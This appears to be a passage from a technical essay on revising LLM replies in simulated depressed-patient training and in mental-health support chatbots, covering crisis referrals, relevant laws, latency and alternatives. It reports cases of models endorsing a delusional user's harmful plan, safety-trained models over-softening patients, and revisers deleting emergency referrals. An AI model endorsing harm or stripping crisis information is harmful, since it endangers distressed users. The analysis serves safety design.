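The revised reply is gentler, but it gives the trainee the wrong information about the patient. Holderried and colleagues asked students to place their depressed patients on a scale with four stages: a passive wish to be dead, suicidal thoughts, plans or preparations, and suicidal actions. The draft describes a plan, which is the third stage, but the revision mentions only thoughts, which are the second. It also adds a reason for hope that may not be in the case file. A trainee who relies on this reply will underestimate the danger and may not ask about the day the patient has chosen.

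Several studies suggest that models already soften such characters when they write the draft. Liu, Brie and colleagues (2025) argue in *Eeyore* that training general-purpose models to be positive, supportive and safe limits how well they can express depressive thinking or thoughts of self-harm, even with a careful prompt. They trained a small model on 3,042 conversations related to depression and then on experts' preferences between replies. This model sounded more authentic than GPT-4o and followed patient profiles more closely. The result fits their argument, but training on real depressive speech could have helped even if safety training was not the problem.

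*Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that models play characters less faithfully as the characters become less moral, and suggests that safety training is the cause. Deceitful and manipulative characters were among the hardest to play. A model playing a suicidal patient who is hiding her plans also has to mislead the trainee convincingly, even though the patient is not a villain.

Sabour, NG and colleagues (2026) agree in *PatientAct* that simulated clients are too cooperative and often resolve their main problems in a single session. But they attribute this to patient profiles that don't explain why the person behaves as they do, and to systems that make every fact equally easy to reveal. If they are right, removing a safety reviser would not be enough to make simulated clients realistic.

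Hoang and colleagues found that simulated depressed patients' moods also turned positive too quickly. With all seven models, Roleplay-doh's patients matched the human speakers' emotional tone less closely than did patients from the other framework, which does not revise replies in this way. The gap ranged from 1.4 to 15.6 points on a 100-point scale. As with reply length, other differences between the frameworks could explain this.

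Models sometimes exaggerate a patient's illness instead of softening it. In the study by Holderried and colleagues, nearly all the misleading answers made the depression look worse. A safety reviser might happen to cancel out some of that exaggeration, but the case file is a much better guide to how ill the patient should seem.

A safety rule for this exercise should cover content that could harm the trainee, such as details of a suicide method or encouragement to self-harm. It should explicitly allow the patient to express hopelessness, say that she has a plan, and refuse help. The checker also needs to be told which character is speaking. After the interview, the system used by Nobile and colleagues switches from Sophie, the patient, to Camille, a psychologist who gives the trainee feedback. A rule against expressing despair would suit Camille, but it would prevent Sophie from expressing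 the hopelessness that her role requires.

The trainee may need support too. The staff in the French study rated their discomfort 5.21 out of 10 on average, though their answers varied widely. A notice beside the chat can list places to find help, so the simulated patient doesn't have to mention them. If a trainee seems to be describing their own suicidal thoughts, the system should stop the role-play and show a prewritten message.

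### A support chatbot with a real user

A support chatbot needs nearly the opposite treatment, because the person in distress is real. Suppose a user says he has hardly slept for a week, his thoughts are racing, and he is afraid of what he might do. The draft reads: "This sounds like bipolar disorder. Stop taking your antidepressant, because it can make this worse. If you might hurt yourself, call emergency services now."

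If the rule only forbids the chatbot to diagnose, the reviser may delete the first sentence and leave the rest. The user still receives treatment advice based on the deleted diagnosis, but he can no longer see what the advice assumed. The revision also keeps the most dangerous sentence, since stopping an antidepressant suddenly can be harmful. A checker that looks only for the name of an illness would accept this revision.

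The reviser could also remove too much. If it treats everything medical as forbidden, it may replace the instruction to call emergency services with a few sympathetic words. A better revision would be: "I can't tell you what is causing this. Please speak to a doctor today, and don't change your medicine before you do. If you might hurt yourself, call emergency services now."

A length limit can cause the same loss. Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, tested a GPT-4o chatbot that helps users plan activities to improve their mood. Its prompt limits messages to 30 words and requires a referral to emergency services if the user mentions suicidal thoughts. The system had no reviser, but if one were added, it might cut the referral from a 45-word draft to meet the limit. The rules should rank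 the referral above the limit.

Ten therapists and trainee therapists rated 48 conversations between this chatbot and simulated users. They gave message safety 5.90 out of 6, the highest of their ratings for therapeutic skills. Their main criticism was weak clinical reasoning, for instance about whether an activity suited the user. A reviser that only removed forbidden words would not fix this. They rated the difficulty of the simulated users at 1.23 out of 6, so the safety score is weak evidence of how the chatbot would handle a crisis.

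A safety checker also needs the conversation, because a reply can be harmful by agreeing with something harmful the user said. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compares two conversations in which a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, talks to a simulated school principal with suicidal thoughts. The model responds with concern and suggests that he talk to someone when he is only distressed, but it endorses his harmful plan when he also has delusions. A warm, approving reply might look harmless to a checker that isn't given the plan. A reviser built on the same model might endorse the plan too.

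When the user may be in immediate danger, blocking the draft and sending a fixed crisis message is safer than revising it. Clinicians can write and check this message in advance, and an ordinary program can insert it, so no reviser can delete the phone number. In less urgent conversations, the system can revise the draft and have a program confirm that the revision keeps any referral.

### What the law requires

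A chatbot may be illegal even if its drafts are revised perfectly. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (2025), in force since 1 August 2025, forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public in the state, explicitly including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

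The Illinois General Assembly defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health. A chatbot that treats depression can therefore fall under the ban even if a reviser removes every diagnosis.

Licensed professionals may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and keeping records, but they may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients. In a clinical or professional setting, therapeutic communication includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress. The better revision for the frightened user could therefore be illegal if a therapist's chatbot sent it to a client. A professional may use treatment recommendations written by AI only after reviewing and approving them, and a second model can't give that approval.

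The Act also bars licensed professionals from letting AI detect emotions or mental states. A checker that reads clients' messages for signs of suicidal thinking arguably does this, so adding a safety stage could create a new legal problem.

The Act exempts publicly available self-help materials and educational resources that don't claim to offer therapy. Some wellness chatbots might qualify, depending on how they are presented and how regulators read the exemption. The peer support exemption covers people who have experienced mental illness or addiction, which a chatbot hasn't. A simulated patient seems to fall outside the law altogether, because the trainee is practising a skill and not receiving therapy.

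Compliance with two California laws passed in 2025 depends more on what the chatbot writes. Senate Bill 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Assembly Bill 489 forbids AI systems to imply that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. A reviser could help an operator comply with both, for example by deleting "as your therapist" from a draft, but deleting a crisis referral could put the operator in breach of Senate Bill 243.

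## What revision costs, and the alternatives to it

A chatbot usually shows its reply while the model is still writing it, so the user can start reading almost at once. Revision largely rules out this streaming. If a draft begins "I think it's", the next words could be "stress" or "major depressive disorder", so the system has to wait for the whole draft before checking it. The system could check and release one sentence at a time, but this saves little time because a simulated patient often speaks only one or two sentences. It also couldn't take back the first sentence if the second showed that the reply reveals too much.

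Each added step makes replies slower. Qu and colleagues' simulated patient, which uses five agents, took about 3 seconds to reply. In early tests with the model's reasoning mode switched on, it took over 18 seconds. A trainee would wait six minutes in total for twenty replies at 18 seconds each.

### Tokens and seconds per reply

Suppose that each model call reads 2,000 tokens of instructions, case file and conversation, and writes 30 tokens, or about 22 words. The model takes half a second to start writing and another half second to finish, so each call takes one second. Real prompts and speeds vary widely, but the example shows how tokens and time add up.

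| Design | Calls per reply | Tokens per reply | Wait for the first word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only, streamed | 1 | 2,030 | 0.5 s |
| Reviser rewrites every draft | 2 | 4,060 | 1.5 s |
| Program checks, reviser rewrites one in five | 1.2 | 2,436 | 1.0 s, or 1.5 s if rewritten |
| Model checks, reviser rewrites one in five | 2.2 | 4,466 | 2.0 s, or 2.5 s if rewritten |
| Same, with a second check of each rewrite | 2.4 | 4,872 | 2.0 s, or 4.0 s if rewritten |

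A rewrite can stream if nothing checks it afterwards, so the trainee waits 1.5 seconds in the second row and not 2.

In this example, using a model to check which drafts need revision saves no money. Rewriting every draft uses fewer tokens and produces replies sooner than checking every draft and rewriting one in five, because each check is itself a model call. The reason to check is to keep the reviser from changing good drafts. A program that checks only form costs almost nothing to run.

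A designer can also use more tokens to save time. The checker and the reviser can start together once the draft is complete, and the system can discard the rewrite if the draft passes. Every reply is then ready after two seconds and uses 6,090 tokens, but the reviser has to work without the checker's feedback.

The patient's words make up only 1.5% of the tokens in a call. The rest is the prompt, so shortening the reviser's prompt saves far more tokens than shortening the reply. If that prompt were 500 tokens instead of 2,000, rewriting every draft would take 2,560 tokens per reply instead of 4,060.

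### Spoken interviews

Revision is even harder to fit into spoken role-play. Older voice systems turn the trainee's speech into text, have a language model write a reply, and turn that reply into speech. A reviser can edit the reply before it is spoken, although each step adds delay. Newer speech-to-speech models take in and produce sound directly. They usually respond faster and can vary their tone of voice. Revising their replies would mean holding back the sound, transcribing it, rewriting the text and synthesising new speech, which would lose much of that speed and expression.

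In *Conversational AI for Virtual Standardized Patients using a Speech-to-Speech LLM* (Emerson, Evanini and colleagues, 2026), 20 third-year medical students interviewed four patients played by Amazon's Nova Sonic. The 75 usable interviews averaged 267 seconds and about 40 turns, half of them the patient's, and the patient's turns averaged 21 words. Student and patient together spoke about 144 words a minute, roughly the pace of one person talking without a break, so the pauses must have been short. If revision had delayed each of the patient's replies by two seconds, the average interview would have been about 15% longer. Students already listed delays among the technical problems.

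A reviser could have improved these patients' replies. In the survey, 14 of the 20 students said the replies sometimes or often seemed inappropriate or confusing. Several said the patient took over the doctor's role, often after the student had paused. In one transcript, a student says only "okay" to a patient who has been vomiting for three days, and the patient replies that he is sorry to hear what the doctor is going through. After another "okay", he proposes medication and promises to monitor the doctor's blood sugar.

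A text checker would easily catch this, but the trainee might hear the reply before the checker had a transcript. A speech system could instead check the transcript after the interview and list the answers the trainee should disregard.

A text reviser also can't correct a tone of voice. In *Style Amnesia* (2025), users asked two speech models to change their style partway through a conversation. Both did so, but they kept a new accent better than a new emotion in later turns. A speech model playing a depressed patient might lose its flat voice in the same way.

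### Which version the drafting model remembers

The drafting model receives the earlier conversation only through its prompt. The designer therefore has to decide whether to include the patient's earlier lines as drafted or as revised, and either choice can cause problems.

Suppose a trainee asks the depressed patient how she has been. The draft names major depressive disorder, and the reviser cuts the reply to "I haven't slept properly since March." If the history keeps the draft rather than the revision, the drafting model continues as though she had named her illness. When the trainee asks what might be causing the bad sleep, the model writes, "Like I said, it's the depression." A reviser that removes only the diagnosis leaves "Like I said", which refers to something the trainee never read. By the third question, the history contains the diagnosis twice, which probably makes another mention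 more likely.

If the history keeps the revised reply, the second draft has no diagnosis to refer back to. But if the reviser over-edits that reply, keeping it can also change the patient's voice in later replies. Suppose the reviser changed the first reply to "I have been experiencing persistent sleep difficulties." The drafting model receives this as the patient's own line and continues in the same formal style. Asked about the cause, the patient says, "I am uncertain of the underlying reason." This breaks no rule about diagnoses or stage directions, so the reviser leaves it unchanged. Asked whether she has seen a doctor, she says, "I have not yet sought medical attention."

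Tests on ordinary chatbots suggest that models inherit style in this way. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, had one model write the first four replies of a conversation and another model continue it. A classifier trained to recognise models by their writing then scored the second model's next reply. On average, the odds it gave that the first model had written this reply were nearly 700 times higher than when the second model had written the whole conversation. The effect was almost as large six turns after the switch, and it did not come from copying phrases.

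In the version closest to revision, Tian kept the content of the earlier replies but rewrote them in the style of a third model. The classifier's odds for that third model rose about sevenfold, or threefold when paraphrases that might have lost content were excluded more strictly. However, a classifier can detect differences that a trainee would miss. Every earlier reply in these tests also had another model's style, while a system with a gate may revise only a few replies.

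Models can also treat text they didn't write as their own. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) replaced the earlier replies in some conversations with unrelated filler, and in one case GPT-5.2 apologised for the "unrelated garbage text" in its earlier replies. With the original replies in place, a model judge found that 14.3% of GPT-5.2's 729 responses carried over an error, an assumption or a habit from an earlier turn. So a fault that a reviser misses could reappear later in the interview.

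Replies written by another model can also improve the ones that follow. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, had nine models finish three-turn conversations in which each turn added new instructions. GPT-5-nano's success rate rose by 13 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the first two replies, while Claude Haiku 4.5's fell by almost 8 points after replies by GPT-5-nano. Of the 72 pairings, 18 differed significantly from having one model write every reply, compared with about four expected by chance. The score partly reflects how well the first model followed the early instructions, so the second model's replies may not account for all of the gain or loss. Still, revised replies that obey the patient's rules might serve as examples for the next draft.

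Removing the old replies altogether is risky. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. This turned 303 of 595 failures into successes (50.9%) and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures (14.7%), though some of these answers might have changed on a second attempt anyway. Calls to software functions improved, while programming got worse. In role-play, removing the replies would also make a simulated patient forget what she had already told the trainee.

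A summary keeps the facts without the wording. Huang and colleagues found that replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping the full text, and sometimes worked better. The summaries also made new replies about 25% shorter. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) describes a more selective method for shopping and travel-planning agents. When a stronger model takes over from a weaker one, the system summarises the weaker model's part of the history and keeps the stronger model's part word for word.

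For a simulated patient, the conversation history should normally contain the replies the trainee read, because the trainee's questions respond to them. Qu and colleagues likewise add only validated replies to the history. If later replies start to sound like the reviser, the system could keep unrevised replies verbatim and replace revised ones with notes such as "has told the trainee that she has slept badly since March". This approach adapts methods from other tasks, so a team would need to compare it with the full history in its own interviews.

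### A better prompt

The alternatives to revision avoid some of these drawbacks. The cheapest is to improve the drafting model's prompt, which needs no extra model call and still allows streaming.

One simulated patient in the speech study offered his doctor medication, even though the prompt states in capital letters that the model is a patient and must never act as an assistant or doctor. The prompt also lists forbidden phrases, such as "How can I assist you today?", and supplies example greetings. Emerson and colleagues did not test a simpler prompt, so the capitals and lists may still have prevented other lapses.

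BaHammam had more success with one fault. When three colleagues tried his simulated dental patients before the study, some of the patients asked how they could help. He changed the prompts, and he does not list this fault among those from the students' interviews. His patients still knew too much with the new prompts. He suggests addressing that with a separate gatekeeper stage or further training, but he tested neither.

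He also traced many unnatural phrases to the prompt, which the patients tended to echo. A case file that reads "can't sleep, since March" should therefore produce more natural speech than one that reads "insomnia, onset March".

For the depressed patient, the instruction "write only the words she says aloud" may prevent most stage directions, because it tells the model what to write as well as what to avoid. Rana's results suggest that the diagnosis is harder to prevent by instruction.

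### Withholding the diagnosis

*CP-Env* keeps the diagnosis out of the drafting model's prompt, which adds no delay but doesn't stop the model from writing stage directions. The designer also has to remove every other clue to the diagnosis, including the case title, the names of medicines the patient hasn't started, and test results she hasn't been told.

A team can test whether the model can still infer the illness by giving it the shortened file in a separate call and asking for the most likely diagnosis. If the answer is "depression", as it surely would be for this patient, withholding the name reduces the risk of a leak but doesn't remove it. Withholding the name works better for an illness that only a scan or a blood test can identify.

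Removing too much from the prompt causes other errors. One of BaHammam's simulated patients, asked for a birthday that the prompt didn't contain, invented a date that didn't match the patient's age. Another, asked about fluoride, claimed to be unaware of its benefits in preventing cavities, which no real patient would say. A designer should therefore remove only what the patient wouldn't know and keep the details of the patient's everyday life.

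### Deleting marked text by program

A short program can remove everything between two asterisks. It can do this while the reply streams by holding back text from the first asterisk until the second arrives.

Using a program to delete stage directions fails when the stage direction is the whole answer. If the trainee asks "Have you thought about suicide?" and the draft is "\*nods\*", the program sends an empty message. The program should count the remaining words and request a new draft or a revision if there are too few.

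Deletion works less well for the diagnosis. Removing only the name leaves "I think it's", so the program has to hold back each sentence until it is complete, then delete the whole sentence if it names the diagnosis. This would also delete "My mother had depression", which is family history the trainee may have asked about.

### Drawing a new draft

A new draft from the same model keeps the patient's voice instead of picking up the reviser's style. If one draft in five breaks a rule, and the failures are independent, two drafts in a row will both fail 4% of the time, and three in a row will all fail 0.8% of the time.

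But the failures are rarely independent, because every attempt answers the same question from the same prompt. Stage directions may appear in some attempts and not others, but if the trainee asks the patient what she thinks is wrong, the diagnosis might appear in 90% of drafts. Four drafts in a row would then all contain it 66% of the time. Redrawing therefore helps with occasional lapses but does little about a fault that the question causes.

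In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) restated the role in the prompt at every turn and generated a new reply whenever a reply departed from it. The conversations still contained many inconsistencies, such as simulated depressed patients who recovered after a few turns.

Each new draft also needs another check. To save time, a system can request three drafts at once and send the first that passes. This takes no longer than requesting one draft but uses three times as many tokens.

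### Training a model to rewrite

A team can also train a model specifically to rewrite, as Ji and colleagues did for safety. Hao, Tan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reflective Personalization Optimization* to adapt text to individual users. GPT-4.1-mini first wrote an answer without any information about the user. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, then rewrote it using examples from that user's past.

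The small model was trained in two stages. It first learned from worked examples in which GPT-4.1-mini explained how to get from the general answer to what the user actually wrote. The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many rewrites and training favours those that score well. The number of past examples it received grew from two to six, so that it learned to handle longer and less relevant histories.

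The table shows results on four tasks: tagging films, predicting product ratings, writing titles for a scholar's papers and paraphrasing tweets. The scores for titles and tweets measure how many words match the user's own text. For ratings, a lower number is better.

| Method | Film tags (accuracy) | Ratings (error) | Titles (overlap) | Tweets (overlap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini with the user's history, no rewriter | 0.213 | 0.332 | 0.382 | 0.487 |
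| Untrained rewriter | 0.256 | 0.329 | 0.393 | 0.490 |
| Rewriter trained on worked examples | 0.376 | 0.319 | 0.438 | 0.503 |
| Rewriter with both stages of training | 0.403 | 0.310 | 0.488 | 0.526 |

Training the small rewriter produced nearly all of its improvement on tweets, the task closest to imitating a patient's voice. In the paper's main comparison, the trained rewriter beat the best competing method on tweets by users it had not trained on, 0.499 to 0.471.

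Changing the drafting model made almost no difference. With drafts from DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 or GPT-4o-mini, the tweet score stayed between 0.547 and 0.551. Hao and colleagues take this as evidence that the rewriter works with any drafting model. It may also mean that the rewriter uses little of the draft, since a model can choose a film tag or a rating without a draft. Ning and colleagues' empty-draft test, described earlier, could distinguish these explanations.

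Training a rewriter to enforce the depressed patient's two rules would require pairs of faulty drafts and corrected replies, along with many good drafts to leave unchanged. That is a lot of work for a fix as small as removing asterisks. Training makes more sense for teaching a rewriter how reluctant patients talk, if the team has transcripts. The rewriter still adds a model call to each reply it rewrites, although a small model may be quick.

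### Training the role-player itself

Training the drafting model costs nothing extra during the interview. The model can stream its replies, and the history contains only its own words.

Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B for three roles: a patient seeking counselling, a student with a preferred way of learning, and a partner for casual conversation. GPT-4o-mini had written 100 patient descriptions covering symptoms, habits of thought and ways of coping. During training, the 8B model held whole conversations, and its reward came from a larger Llama model that marked each line as consistent or inconsistent with the persona.

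Consistency rose by 37.6% for the patient, 20.6% for the student and 58.5% for the conversation partner. These appear to be relative gains, because the untrained model scored 0.824 out of 1 as the student in an earlier test, and adding 0.206 would put it above the maximum. It scored 0.657 as the patient in the same test, so a 37.6% gain would bring it to about 0.90, with roughly one line in ten still conflicting with the patient's description. Reinforcement learning beat two other training methods in all three roles, and the improvement lasted in conversations of up to 60 turns.

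The judge agreed with human ratings of the patient's consistency 88% of the time. But the same measure served as both the reward and the main result, so the model may have partly learned what this judge accepts. The researchers report that human ratings of ten conversations also improved.

A simulated patient who never changes gets a perfect score on this measure. But real patients may become more hopeful when a counsellor does well, so a trainee who says the right thing to a simulated patient should see some effect. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their training could penalise such changes.

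The study did not test rules on diagnoses or stage directions. Training could reward replies without asterisks, which a program can count, and penalise any mention of the diagnosis. But the team must be able to train the model, which rules out many commercial models, and a new rule may require more training. With a reviser, the team can add a rule by editing a prompt.

### Choosing a method for each rule

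The four kinds of rule call for different methods, and the evidence for some of these choices is thin.

| Kind of rule | Method to try first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Form, such as no stage directions | Deletion by program, with a new draft if too little text remains | Certain to work if the drafts use asterisks only for actions |
| Knowledge, such as no diagnosis | Withholding the fact, then checking for guesses | Follows from how prompts work; BaHammam's patients show that instructions alone are not enough |
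| Disclosure, such as no unrequested symptoms | Giving the drafting model each fact only once the trainee has asked for it | No results yet; students told Emerson and colleagues that patients volunteered too much despite instructions to share gradually |
| Manner, such as a withdrawn way of speaking | Training the role-player, or a rewriter if the team can't train the role-player | Gains reported by Abdulhai and colleagues for persona consistency and by Hao and colleagues for matching a user's writing |

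A team can combine these methods with a reviser, but each method raises the share of drafts that are already acceptable, so the reviser must damage a smaller fraction of them for revision to do more good than harm. The remaining faults will also be harder to repair, because these methods will have removed the easy ones. A reviser that was worth using at first may therefore no longer be.
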